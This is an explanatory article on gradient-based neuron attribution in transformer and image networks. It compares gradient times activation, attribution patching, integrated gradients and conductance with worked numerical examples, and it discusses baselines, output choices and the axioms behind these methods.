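# Gradient-based neuron attribution in language and vision models: methods, findings and limits

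## What does it mean to hold a neuron responsible for an output?

Gradient-based neuron attribution is a family of methods for estimating how much one unit inside a neural network contributed to the network's output. The network might be a language model, an image classifier, or a model that writes captions for photographs. The researcher picks one output, such as the score a language model assigns to the word "Dublin" after "The capital of Ireland is". The method computes how that output responds to changes in a unit's value and uses the result to give the unit an attribution score. Even a small language model has tens of thousands of such units, so researchers use the scores to rank them and choose a few to examine more closely.

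Researchers have ranked neurons by attribution score to look for those responsible for single facts, visual concepts and the words in a caption. They disagree about what a high score shows, and the disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what these neurons are and how their values affect the output.

### Neurons and activations

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector, a list of numbers, for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Each layer computes an output from the residual stream and adds it back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Attention layers move information between token positions, while feed-forward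 layers, also called MLPs, work on each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector into one score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities.

The neurons sit in the feed-forward layers. Such a layer consists of two matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them. Leaving out bias terms, it computes

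$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(k_i \cdot x),$$

where $x$ is the vector entering the layer, $k_i$ and $v_i$ are vectors of learned weights from the first and the second matrix, and $f$ is the nonlinearity, for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero. A neuron is one index $i$ in this sum. Its activation is $m_i$, a single number that differs from input to input and from one token position to the next, while $k_i$ and $v_i$ stay fixed once training ends. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each, or 36,864 in all.

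Many newer models use a gated variant, which *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes. The layer multiplies the input by two matrices separately, applies a nonlinearity to one of the results, and multiplies the two results element by element before applying the output matrix. The sum above keeps its form, but each neuron's activation is now the product of two numbers.

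A convolutional network, the older standard design for images, slides small filters across the picture. Each filter produces a channel, a grid with one number per location. Each channel counts as one neuron, and researchers often take the average or maximum of the grid when they need a single activation.

### From an activation to a word score

Suppose the model has processed "The capital of Ireland is" and must now score the next word. At the last token position, neuron $i$ adds the vector $m_i v_i$ to the residual stream. Because the unembedding is a linear map, this addition changes the score of a word $w$ by

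$$m_i \,(u_w \cdot v_i),$$

where $u_w$ is the unembedding's vector for that word. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, separate the two factors. The dot product is the same for every input. The activation depends on the input and is the same for every word. Invented figures for three neurons make the consequence visible:

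| Neuron | Activation | Dot product with "Dublin" | Dot product with "Cork" | Added to "Dublin" | Added to "Cork" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| B | 10 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron B has by far the highest activation, so it would rank first by activation alone, but it contributes almost nothing to the answer because the vector it scales points in a direction that has little to do with either word. Neuron A raises the logit of "Dublin" relative to "Cork" by 1.6, which after the softmax multiplies the odds in favor of "Dublin" by about five.

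The score of a single word can also be misleading. A neuron that raises the score of every city name by 2 raises the score of "Dublin" but doesn't help the model choose it over "Cork". Many studies therefore measure the logit difference, which is the score of the right answer minus the score of a chosen wrong one. Geva and colleagues found a similar effect in the last layers of the two models they examined, where a small group of vectors with extreme effects on word scores mostly promotes rare words and leaves the leading candidates where they were.

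This arithmetic covers only the direct route from a neuron to the unembedding, and it omits the normalisation step that most models apply along the way. The vector $m_i v_i$ also remains in the residual stream, where every later layer receives it as part of its input and may amplify or cancel it. A neuron that is active at the token "Ireland" has no direct route to the next-word score, because the model computes that score at the position of "is". The neuron can affect the score only if an attention layer carries its information to that position. Nearly all channels in an image network also lack a direct route, because several layers separate them from the label.

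### Gradients and ablation

A gradient accounts for all of these routes at once. The gradient of an output with respect to an activation is the change in the output per unit of change in the activation, for a very small change. If raising neuron A's activation by 0.01 raises the score of "Dublin" by 0.005, the gradient is 0.5. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes the gradient for every neuron at every position in a single pass backwards from the output.

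A slope measures how sensitive the output is to a neuron's activation, not how much the neuron contributes. On the direct route, neuron C has the steepest slope in the table, 0.9, but contributes nothing because its activation is zero. To estimate contribution, a method multiplies the slope by the difference between the neuron's activation and a baseline, which is a reference activation such as zero. For neuron A, the estimated drop in the score for "Dublin" if the activation fell to zero is 0.5 × 4 = 2.

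The estimate is exact only where the output changes in a straight line. Suppose the output is the probability of "Dublin", the model already puts it at 99.9%, and neuron A affects no other word. Based on the slope at that point, removing the neuron should lower the probability by 0.2 percentage points. The actual drop is about 0.6 points, because the probability curve is nearly flat close to its ceiling and steepens further down. The usual remedy is integrated gradients, which averages the slope over the whole path from baseline to actual value.

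The basic check on any such estimate is ablation, which means replacing the neuron's activation with zero, or with its average over a dataset, and running the model again to see how the output changes. Patching instead inserts the activation that the same neuron had on another input, such as "The capital of France is". *Locate, Steer, and Improve* calls interventions of this kind the gold standard for finding the parts responsible for a behaviour, but gives the computation they require as their drawback. Testing each neuron of the smallest GPT-2 separately takes 36,864 runs for one prompt. Ranking the neurons by gradient takes one forward and one backward pass, so researchers commonly do that first and then ablate the highest-ranked ones.

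Ablation can also mislead. The result depends on the replacement value, and the neuron may rarely be at zero in ordinary text. Redundancy is a harder problem. If either of two neurons is enough to make "Dublin" the top prediction, removing just one may leave the answer unchanged, and a researcher who tests them one at a time will then conclude that neither matters.

### Attribution to inputs, training data and components

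*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) compares three kinds of attribution. Feature attribution scores parts of the input, such as the token "Ireland" or a patch of pixels, by how much they mattered to the output. Data attribution scores training examples, roughly by how the output would change if the developers had left one out. Component attribution, which includes neuron attribution, scores parts of the network. All three use the same techniques (perturbation, gradients and linear approximation), so their formulas can look alike, but the scores from one kind can't be inferred from those of another. For example, the token "Ireland" can be decisive for an answer even when no single neuron is.

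Gradient methods were first applied to inputs. Zhang and colleagues trace the use of gradients as a measure of sensitivity to papers from 2009 and 2010, and the saliency map to Simonyan and colleagues in 2013, who took the gradient of an image label's score with respect to each pixel and displayed the result as an image. Grad-CAM, from 2016, computed gradients at the channels of a hidden layer but still produced a heat map over the input image. Integrated gradients, introduced in 2017, was also designed for inputs. Applying these methods to hidden units required no new mathematics, because the output is also a function of the hidden activations.

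### Feed-forward layers as memories

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) gave an argument for why a search among feed-forward neurons might turn up facts. It compared the feed-forward sum with a key-value memory, which matches an input against a list of keys and returns a blend of the corresponding values. The formulas are almost identical. The vector $k_i$ acts as the key, $v_i$ as the value and the activation as the strength of the match; the one difference is that a key-value memory rescales the match strengths to add up to one. (The resemblance had been noticed earlier; *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) credits the observation to the researchers who introduced the transformer.) On this reading, a neuron could have a key that matches text about Ireland's capital and a value that raises the score of "Dublin", and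 it would be natural to call that pair a stored fact.

In 2020, Geva and colleagues tested both halves of the analogy on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For the keys, they sampled 160 neurons, retrieved the 25 training passages that activated each one most, and had graduate students look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. In the lower layers, the passages often shared a final word, such as "substitutes"; in the upper layers, they more often shared a topic, such as television shows. For the values, the researchers compared the word that each value vector ranked highest with the word that followed the neuron's top passage. The two almost never matched in the lower ten layers. The match rate rose to 3.5% in the layers above, which is a small minority of neurons but thousands of times the chance rate.

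The same paper gives reasons to doubt that one neuron would hold one answer. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of examples, the layer's top word differed from the top word of every individual neuron in it, so the prediction came from the neurons' combined output. Where a neuron did agree with its layer, the word was a common one like "the" or "of" in 60% of cases, unlike "Dublin". The 2022 follow-up is consistent with a more modest claim, that neurons promote groups of related words. In the Wikipedia model, annotators could assign 55% of the top-ranked words of value vectors to a recognisable concept, compared with 23% for random vectors. In GPT-2, the figures were 37% and 16%.

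Dai and colleagues nonetheless started from the memory view when they introduced knowledge neurons, which are feed-forward neurons selected by their attribution scores for a fact, according to Vijayakumar's *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023). *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still presents the feed-forward layer as a knowledge-retrieval module, but calls this "one interpretation".

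### Influence, representation and storage

Authors cite high attribution scores in support of three claims, and the claims differ a good deal in strength.

The weakest claim is that the neuron influences the output. For neuron A, this means that "Dublin" would have received a different score if the neuron's activation had been different. Ablation or patching determines whether this is true, but only for the prompt and replacement value tested. Passing this test doesn't show what the neuron is for, since a neuron that helps with every English sentence would pass too.

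A claim that the neuron represents a concept, such as Ireland, also needs evidence from the input side. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) proposes two tests, which it illustrates with a neuron that supposedly represents the years 2000 to 2003. In the first, which is observational, the neuron should be active on every expression for one of those years and on nothing else, so inactivity on "2001" and activity on "pizza" both count as errors. A neuron that passes encodes the concept, but the model might not use it. The second test therefore intervenes on the neuron. It gives the model "The year after Y is" with some year for Y, and replaces the neuron's activation with its activation from a prompt with a different year. The answer should change to match the second prompt. Huang and colleagues tested descriptions that GPT-4 had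 written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. The descriptions only partly matched the activations, and the interventions produced no evidence that the neurons played the causal role described.

Attribution scores and ablation give evidence only about how a neuron affects the output. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026), a paper on image networks, objects that studies which set activations to zero identify the neurons a model relies on but don't show whether descriptions of those neurons are correct. To test what a neuron responds to, image researchers have an established procedure called Network Dissection, which measures the overlap between a neuron's activation map and the regions of an image labelled with a concept. The result of any such test depends on the data used. Vijayakumar describes work by Bolukbasi and colleagues on the language model BERT in which the same neurons appeared to have different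 meanings on different datasets.

The strongest claim is that the neuron stores the fact in its own weights, $k_i$ and $v_i$, which implies that changing them changes the fact. Huang and colleagues treat successful intervention as a precondition for any claim about where a model stores a concept, since otherwise editing the neuron would have no effect. But a neuron can pass that test by relaying what an earlier layer has already retrieved, so evidence for storage has to be more specific. The neuron should matter across different wordings of the fact, and ablating it should damage "The capital of Ireland is" while sparing "The capital of France is" and "The currency of Ireland is". Rewriting its weights should also change the model's answers to questions that depend on the fact, such as which city an ambassador to Ireland would normally live in. The control is an equally large edit to neurons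 with low scores. If that works just as well, the success of the original edit is not evidence of where the fact was stored.

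## How do gradients become a score for one neuron?

The scores cited for these claims come from a few closely related formulas. They differ in what they vary from its baseline to its actual value (one activation, a layer of activations or the network's input) and in the number of points along that path where they evaluate the gradient. Here $F$ is the chosen output, $m_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ on the given prompt, and $m_i'$ is its baseline.

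### Scores from a single gradient

The plain gradient, $\partial F/\partial m_i$, costs one backward pass for all neurons together. With a baseline of zero, the estimate of a neuron's contribution is the gradient multiplied by the activation:

$$m_i\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial m_i}.$$

Researchers call this score gradient times activation. It still costs one backward pass.

Zero is often the wrong comparison. A neuron that responds to the word "capital" helps the model produce a city after "The capital of Ireland is", so it can score highly without having anything to do with Ireland. Attribution patching takes the baseline from a counterfactual input instead, such as "The capital of France is":

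$$(m_i - m_i')\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial m_i}.$$

The neuron for "capital" is about equally active on both prompts, so its score is now close to zero. The formula approximates the effect of patching in the other prompt's activation. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a first-order approximation under the older name "input times gradient". Attribution patching needs two forward passes, one for each prompt, and one backward pass.

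Both scores go wrong when the slope at the actual activation differs from the slope at the values leading up to it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so both scores are zero, even though moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output by 1.

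Gradient times activation can also overstate a neuron's contribution. Suppose the output is $\max(y-1, 0)$ and the neuron's activation $y$ is 1.1. The output is 0.1 and the slope is 1, so the score is 1.1, eleven times the output. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) use this function to illustrate overshooting in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, but they place the activation just below 1, where the slope and the score are both zero, instead of just above 1, where the overshooting occurs.

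### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients (IG) averages the slope along a straight line from the baseline to the actual value. With activations in place of the network's inputs, the formula of Sundararajan and colleagues is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (m_i - m_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial m_i}\bigl(m' + \alpha\,(m - m')\bigr)\,d\alpha,$$

where $m$ and $m'$ without an index stand for the whole list of activations that the method moves, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual values. In the flat-topped example above, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives the correct score of 1. Software replaces the integral with an average over a finite number of points, each of which costs one forward and one backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues put the usual number at 20 to 300.

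They argued for the method from axioms because they distrusted the available experiments. If a researcher deletes the highest-scoring pixels of an image and the label's score drops, the ranking may have been good, or the network may simply never have seen an image with holes in it. They found no empirical test that could separate a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or an unnatural input. Their axioms are:

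- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one variable and the outputs differ too, that variable has a non-zero score.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function yield the same scores.
- Additivity to the total, which the literature calls completeness: the scores sum to $F(m) - F(m')$.
- Linearity: if $F$ is a weighted sum of two functions, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.
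- Dummy: a variable on which $F$ does not depend has a score of zero.
- Symmetry: two variables that can swap places without changing $F$, and that have equal values and equal baselines, have equal scores.

IG satisfies all six. The local gradient fails sensitivity, as the flat-topped function shows. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass scores backwards through the network one layer at a time, fail implementation invariance. They replace backpropagation's derivatives with finite differences, for which the chain rule does not generally hold. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SmoothGrad and SHAP as also satisfying implementation invariance.

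When the variables are neurons, that axiom makes sense only for the part of the network after the chosen layer, with the layer's activations as its input. Two networks can produce the same output for every input and still have completely different hidden layers, so "neuron 7" need not receive the same score in both.

### One neuron at a time, or a whole layer together

The IG formula does not specify which activations to vary. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) defines an attribution score using a path that varies one neuron. The output is the probability of the correct answer when neuron $i$ is set to a given value and the model computes everything else as usual. To compute the score, they integrate the gradient of this probability with respect to the neuron's value, from zero to its actual activation.

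For a path of this kind, the integral has a simple answer. Let $g(t)$ be the output when neuron $i$ has the value $t$ and the other neurons in its layer keep their actual activations. Later layers recompute their values from the result. By the fundamental theorem of calculus,

$$m_i\int_0^1 g'(\alpha\, m_i)\,d\alpha = g(m_i) - g(0).$$

The right-hand side is the original output minus the output with the neuron set to zero, so the one-neuron integral equals the effect of ablating that neuron. If the baseline is instead the neuron's activation on a counterfactual input, the integral equals the effect of patching in that activation. A researcher who followed the printed formula literally would compute 20 gradients per neuron to approximate a number that one extra forward pass gives exactly.

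The result is different if all the neurons in a layer move from the baseline together. Additivity then guarantees that their scores sum to the effect of ablating the whole layer. Each score is one neuron's share of that effect, and it need not equal the effect of any single ablation. (In a transformer, the residual stream carries the output of earlier layers past the ablated one, so the comparison is with a model that lacks this layer's neurons, not with a model that has received no prompt.)

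Two small functions, both with a zero baseline, show how far the readings can diverge. The first is $f = ab$, with activations $a = 2$ and $b = 3$. The second is $f = \min(1, a+b)$, with $a = b = 1$.

| | Gradient times activation | IG, one neuron at a time | IG, both together | Actual change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $ab$: score of $a$ | 6 | 6 | 3 | |
| $ab$: score of $b$ | 6 | 6 | 3 | |
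| $ab$: sum | 12 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| $\min(1,a+b)$: score of $a$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | |
| $\min(1,a+b)$: score of $b$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | |
| $\min(1,a+b)$: sum | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The two neurons in the product interact, because each has an effect only when the other is active. Setting either to zero removes the whole output of 6, so scoring them one at a time gives each neuron 6 and counts the same output twice. When both neurons move together, the slope with respect to $a$ equals the current value of $b$, which is $3\alpha$. Its average over the path is 1.5, and multiplying by $a = 2$ gives 3. Both scores are correct, but 6 is how much the output falls if a researcher removes the neuron, while 3 is the neuron's share of the joint effect.

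The capped sum combines saturation with redundancy. The two activations add up to 2, but the output can't exceed 1, so the local gradient is zero. Removing one neuron doesn't change the output, because the other is enough to keep it at 1. Integrating along a one-neuron path doesn't help either, because the other neuron stays at 1 throughout and so does the output. IG solves the saturation problem for the flat-topped function even with a single variable, but when other neurons keep the output at its ceiling, only the joint path reaches the region where the output still responds. Along this path, the gradient for each neuron is 1 until $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0 afterwards, so each neuron scores 0.5. To confirm these scores by ablation, a researcher has to remove both neurons together.

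Judging by the running time reported in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai and colleagues very probably used one path per layer rather than one per neuron. Their model, BERT-base, has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, and they used 20 steps. With nine prompts, each fact took an average of 13.3 seconds on V100 graphics cards. One path per neuron would have required about 6.6 million gradient evaluations per fact, or half a million per second, while one path per layer requires 2,160, or about 160 per second. If this inference, which was not checked against the source code, is right, the published scores divide a layer's effect among its neurons, whereas the printed equation describes ablating one neuron. The documentation for the open-source replication *knowledge neurons* gives a similarly short running time, estimating about a day on one GPU for the search and follow-up tests on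 the same collection of facts, or roughly three seconds per fact.

More recent work has the same mismatch between the formula and the computation reported. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write IG as an intervention on one unit, whose activation moves from its value on a counterfactual input to its value on the original. Taken literally, that integral is the exact effect of patching the unit. But they report using ten backward passes, which is too few to follow a separate path for every neuron in an eight-billion-parameter model.

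### Paths that start at the input

Another option is to leave the neurons alone and move the network's input from a baseline $x'$, for instance a black image, to the actual input $x$. Every neuron's activation then changes as it normally would in response. Dhamdhere and colleagues call the resulting score conductance. For neuron $i$ it is

$$\mathrm{Cond}_i = \sum_p (x_p - x_p')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial m_i}\,\frac{\partial m_i}{\partial x_p}\,d\alpha,$$

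where $p$ runs over the input variables, such as pixels. The formula is less complicated than it looks. Summed over all pixels, the terms $(x_p - x_p')\,\partial m_i/\partial x_p$ give the rate at which the neuron's activation changes along the path. So conductance equals

$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial m_i}\,\frac{dm_i}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha,$$

which adds up, step by step, the change in the neuron's activation times the slope of the output at that moment. Suppose a neuron computes $y = 2x$, the output is $\min(y, 1)$, and $x$ goes from 0 to 1. (Dhamdhere and colleagues print "max" in this example, but their numbers require "min".) At the end of the path the slope is zero, so gradient times activation gives 0. Along the path, the activation rises from 0 to 1 while the slope is 1, and from 1 to 2 while the slope is 0. The conductance is 1, as it should be for the only neuron on the way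 to an output of 1.

Dhamdhere and colleagues proved that if all the information passes through a hidden layer, the conductances of that layer's neurons sum to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. The feed-forward neurons of one transformer layer don't meet this condition because the residual stream bypasses them, so their conductances alone need not add up to that difference.

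Keeping the pixels separate instead of summing over them shows which parts of the image a neuron's contribution came from. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) gives an efficient method for a similar problem, finding the neurons that contributed to a chosen region of an attribution map.

Computing conductance directly from the first formula is slow because it requires the derivative of every neuron with respect to the input. Dhamdhere and colleagues report that their implementation scaled badly, so they restricted one comparison to 100 images. Lundstrom and colleagues credit Shrikumar and colleagues (2018) with speeding up the computation. One way to do this is to use the second formula, recording each neuron's activation at successive steps and subtracting. This needs only one forward and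 one backward pass per step for all neurons in all layers.

Internal influence, which Leino and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses the same path but omits the change in activation:

$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial m_i}\,d\alpha.$$

Internal influence is the output's average sensitivity to the neuron. Dhamdhere and colleagues object that its sign can be wrong. If a neuron computes $y = -x$, the output is $y$, and the input goes from 0 to 1, the output falls from 0 to −1, but internal influence is +1, while conductance is −1. The objection is fair if the score is supposed to measure the neuron's contribution, but +1 is the correct slope of the output with respect to the neuron.

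*Matryoshka Attribution* includes a hybrid of the two ideas, which averages the slope along a line between two inputs and then multiplies it by the difference in the neuron's activation between them. The scores may not add up to the change in output if the activation changes at an uneven rate along that line.

For a model the size of BERT-base and 20 steps, the costs for one prompt compare as follows.

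| Score | What moves | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient times activation | nothing | 1 |
| Attribution patching | nothing; a second prompt supplies the baseline | 1 |
| IG, one neuron at a time | one activation | 737,280 |
| IG, one layer at a time | the 3,072 activations of a layer | 240 |
| Internal influence, conductance with subtraction | the input, and with it every activation | 20 |
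| Ablation of each neuron | one activation, in a single jump | none, but 36,864 forward passes |

Dhamdhere and colleagues compared four scores on an Inception network, an image classifier, treating each filter as a unit. For each of 100 images, they took the ten filters that a method ranked highest and measured how much the label's score dropped when they ablated each filter separately. The correlation between the attribution score and the drop was 0.92 for gradient times activation, 0.79 for conductance, 0.487 for internal influence and 0.07 for activation alone. They warn that this test favours gradient times activation because they removed the filters one by one. By the ablation identity, the drop after a single ablation equals the one-at-a-time integral, which gradient times activation estimates with a straight line, whereas conductance divides up a change in which all filters move together.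 We therefore can't use the experiment to rank conductance against gradient times activation, but it is strong evidence against ranking filters by activation alone.

Ablating several filters at once is a better test of a joint score. On average, ablating 3.7 high-conductance filters was enough to change the predicted label, and only three of the 100 images required more than ten. Ablating the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the label for only five images.

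In another experiment, Dhamdhere and colleagues used each score to select a few filters, then trained a small classifier on them to distinguish five kinds of image, such as five breeds of dog. With five filters, accuracy averaged over four such tasks was 69% for conductance, 57% for gradient times activation, 49% for internal influence and 47% for activation. With 20 filters, conductance's lead over gradient times activation shrank to about three percentage points. This test measures whether the filters carry information about the label, which differs from whether the original network relied on them.

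### Probability, log-probability or logit difference

The three studies just described use different outputs, and this choice can change how the neurons rank. Dai and colleagues use the probability of the correct answer, Dhamdhere and colleagues use the label's score before the softmax, and Arora, Wu and colleagues use the logit difference.

For a single gradient on a single prompt, probability and log-probability always give the same ranking. The derivative of the probability $p$ equals $p$ times the derivative of $\log p$, so switching between them multiplies every neuron's score by the same number. The rankings can separate once a researcher averages over prompts. Consider a neuron that raises only the logit of the correct answer. A small increase in that logit changes the three outputs at these rates:

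| Probability of the correct answer | Change in probability | Change in log-probability | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |

When scores are averaged over prompts, using probability as the output gives the most weight to prompts where the model is undecided. Log-probability gives the most weight to prompts where the correct answer is unlikely, and the logit difference weights all prompts equally. For example, one neuron might add 1 to the correct answer's logit when that answer has a probability of 50%, while another adds 2 when it has a probability of 1%. The first neuron scores higher with probability as the output (0.25 against about 0.02) but lower with log-probability (0.5 against 1.98). The same effect occurs within a single prompt in IG because $p$ changes along the path, so with probability as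 the output, the steps where the model is undecided dominate the average.

The logit difference can rank neurons differently from the other two, even for a single gradient on a single prompt, because it ignores every word except the chosen pair. Suppose a model gives "Dublin" 60%, "Cork" 10% and "the" 30%. One neuron lowers the logit of "Cork" by 2, and another lowers the logit of "the" by 2. Gradient times activation gives them scores of 2 and 0 for the logit difference between "Dublin" and "Cork", but 0.2 and 0.6 for the log-probability of "Dublin", which reverses their order. The logit difference is better for finding neurons that distinguish Irish cities, and the log-probability is better for finding every neuron that helps the model say "Dublin".

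The logit difference has no upper limit, so part of a network can produce a larger value than the whole. Arora, Acharya and colleagues criticise a common benchmark measure because this lets one part of a network score far above 100%, which can hide poor results elsewhere in the average. They also cite Makelov and colleagues, who point out that the logit difference has the advantage of registering effects too small to change the model's answer.

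When an answer has several tokens, one must also decide how to score a neuron across them. For GPT-style models, the *knowledge neurons* replication runs IG once for each answer token and averages the results, so a neuron that matters for only one of three tokens loses two thirds of its score for that token.

### The baseline

In the product example, the baseline alone can determine which neuron ranks first. If the reference values are $a' = 2$ and $b' = 0$, then $a$ does not change from its reference value and scores 0, while $b$ scores 6. With $a' = 0$ and $b' = 3$, the scores swap. Either pair could be the average over a dataset in which one neuron is usually active and the other usually inactive.

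Image researchers met the problem when scoring input pixels. With a black image as the baseline, every black pixel scores zero because it doesn't differ from its reference value. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a network recognising a blackbird, where the black pixels presumably matter. They list several remedies from other researchers. One averages the scores from a black and a white baseline, and others use blurred or noisy images as baselines. Erion and colleagues (2021) average over real training images, arguing that a uniformly black or white picture is unlike anything the network has seen.

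A zero baseline has the same defect for neurons. A neuron at zero always gets an attribution score of zero, even if its inactivity is informative. For example, a neuron might suppress "Dublin" on most prompts but be inactive on this one. Compared with its average activation, its inactivity raises the model's score for "Dublin", so a mean baseline would give the neuron a positive attribution score.

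The mean has its own drawback, which the AI safety organisation Apollo Research explains in *Interpretability*, a post on integrated gradients. The average activation of a later layer is generally not what the layer would compute from the average activations of the layer before it, so scores that add up within one layer don't add up from one layer to the next. Zero can fail in the same way because, for example, a sigmoid function turns an input of 0 into 0.5. Apollo Research concludes that it has no principled way to choose.

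A counterfactual input avoids an arbitrary reference value, but it requires matched pairs of prompts. Such pairs may not exist for ordinary text, so Arora, Wu and colleagues repeated their comparison of different types of internal unit with a zero baseline. They reached the same overall conclusions as with counterfactual baselines. This supports their comparison of unit types, but it doesn't show that the same individual neurons scored highest under both baselines.

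### The number of steps

Dai and colleagues approximate the integral with 20 equally spaced points, using the slope at the upper end of each interval. For the product $ab$ with both neurons moving together, the slope grows along the path, so this method overestimates the integral. The average of $1/20, 2/20, \ldots, 20/20$ is 0.525 instead of 0.5, so each neuron scores 3.15 instead of 3. With $N$ steps, the error is $3/N$, which is 0.3 for 10 steps and 0.01 for 300.

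An error of this size leaves $a$ and $b$ tied, because both scores rise equally, but it can change how they rank against a third variable. Suppose the output is $ab + c$ with $c = 3.1$. The exact scores for $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 3, 3 and 3.1, so $c$ ranks first. With 20 steps, the scores are 3.15, 3.15 and 3.1, so $c$ ranks last. Taking the slope in the middle of each interval, or averaging the slopes at its two ends, gives exactly 3 for both $a$ and $b$. Captum, a software library for attribution, offers these variants and by default uses Gauss-Legendre integration with 50 points, spaced unevenly to reduce the error.

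Exact scores on the joint path add up to the change in output, so a researcher can check approximate scores by comparing their sum with that change. The two approximate scores for $ab$ sum to 6.3, but the output changed by 6, so at least one score is wrong. Errors of opposite sign can cancel in the sum, however, so a correct total doesn't guarantee a correct ranking.

In deep networks, the gradient can fluctuate sharply from one point to the next. Lundstrom and colleagues name this as the usual explanation for noisy IG scores, and Arora, Wu and colleagues cite evidence from Makino and colleagues that IG is noisy on deep models and expensive to compute accurately. (The replacement they adopt, RelP, needs only one backward pass.)

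Using more steps does not remove all of IG's instability. For $f = \min(a, b)$ and a zero baseline, IG gives the entire score to the smaller activation, because the output equals that activation along the whole line from the baseline. With $a = 1$ and $b = 1.01$, neuron $a$ scores 1 and $b$ scores 0. With $a = 1.01$ and $b = 1$, the scores swap. Lundstrom and colleagues show that this extreme sensitivity to small changes can arise for a common class of functions.

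### Why a straight line?

A straight line is only one of many paths from the baseline to the actual activations. Another raises $a$ to its full value first and then $b$, which produces different scores. Sundararajan and colleagues defended the straight line by first claiming that only methods that integrate the gradient along some path satisfy implementation invariance, additivity, linearity and the dummy axiom. They then argued that, among single paths, only the straight line also satisfies symmetry.

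For the claim about paths, they relied on a theorem by Friedman (2004) from the economics of cost sharing, in which several participants divide the cost of a common project. Lundstrom and colleagues show that the theorem doesn't carry over to neural networks, because it assumes that costs never fall when someone demands more and that shares are never negative. A network's output can fall as an activation rises, so negative scores have to be allowed. A path that overshoots and doubles back then also satisfies the four axioms, but it can give a variable a negative score even in a function that only ever increases. No average of paths that never reverse can do that, so the claim is false as stated. Lundstrom and colleagues repair it by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which rules out negative scores where the function never decreases.

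The symmetry step is also weaker than it looks. Lundstrom and colleagues cite Lerma and Lucas (2021), who found that it is easy to construct other single paths that satisfy all the axioms, though none is as simple as the straight line. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over several paths allows further methods, such as Shapley-Shubik, which switches the variables from baseline to actual value one at a time and averages over every possible order. For $\min(a, b)$ with $a = 1$ and $b = 3$, Shapley-Shubik gives each variable 0.5, whereas IG gives $a$ the full 1. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective" and object mainly to the amount of computation Shapley-Shubik requires, since 10,000 pixels have an astronomical number of orderings.

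Apollo Research replaces symmetry with a requirement about coordinates. The activations of a layer form a vector, whose components depend on the choice of axes. If one axis points along the vector, only the component on that axis is non-zero, and Apollo Research requires that this component receive the whole score and the others none. A straight path from the baseline meets the requirement because it never leaves that axis. Any other path leaves the axis and returns, and for some functions this gives a score to a direction in which the activation is zero at both ends. Apollo Research argues that averaging over several paths that never reverse can't always remove these unwanted scores, so only the straight path meets the requirement.

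The argument relies on the same theorem by Friedman, so it has the gap that Lundstrom and colleagues identified and needs their additional axiom or a similar one. It also determines only the shape of the path. Every coordinate is measured from the baseline, where the path begins, and the post leaves the choice of baseline open.

For neurons, the most important assumption is that no set of axes is special. This is plausible for the residual stream, but in a feed-forward layer the nonlinearity acts on each neuron's value separately, so rotating the axes before the nonlinearity would change what the layer computes. Arora, Wu and colleagues call neuron activations a privileged basis for this reason. A defender of the coordinate argument could reply that the rest of the network receives only the sum of the neurons' output vectors, where individual neurons can no longer be distinguished. But a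 researcher who wants to score individual neurons has already chosen a set of axes, and so has less reason to insist that the method treat all sets of axes alike.

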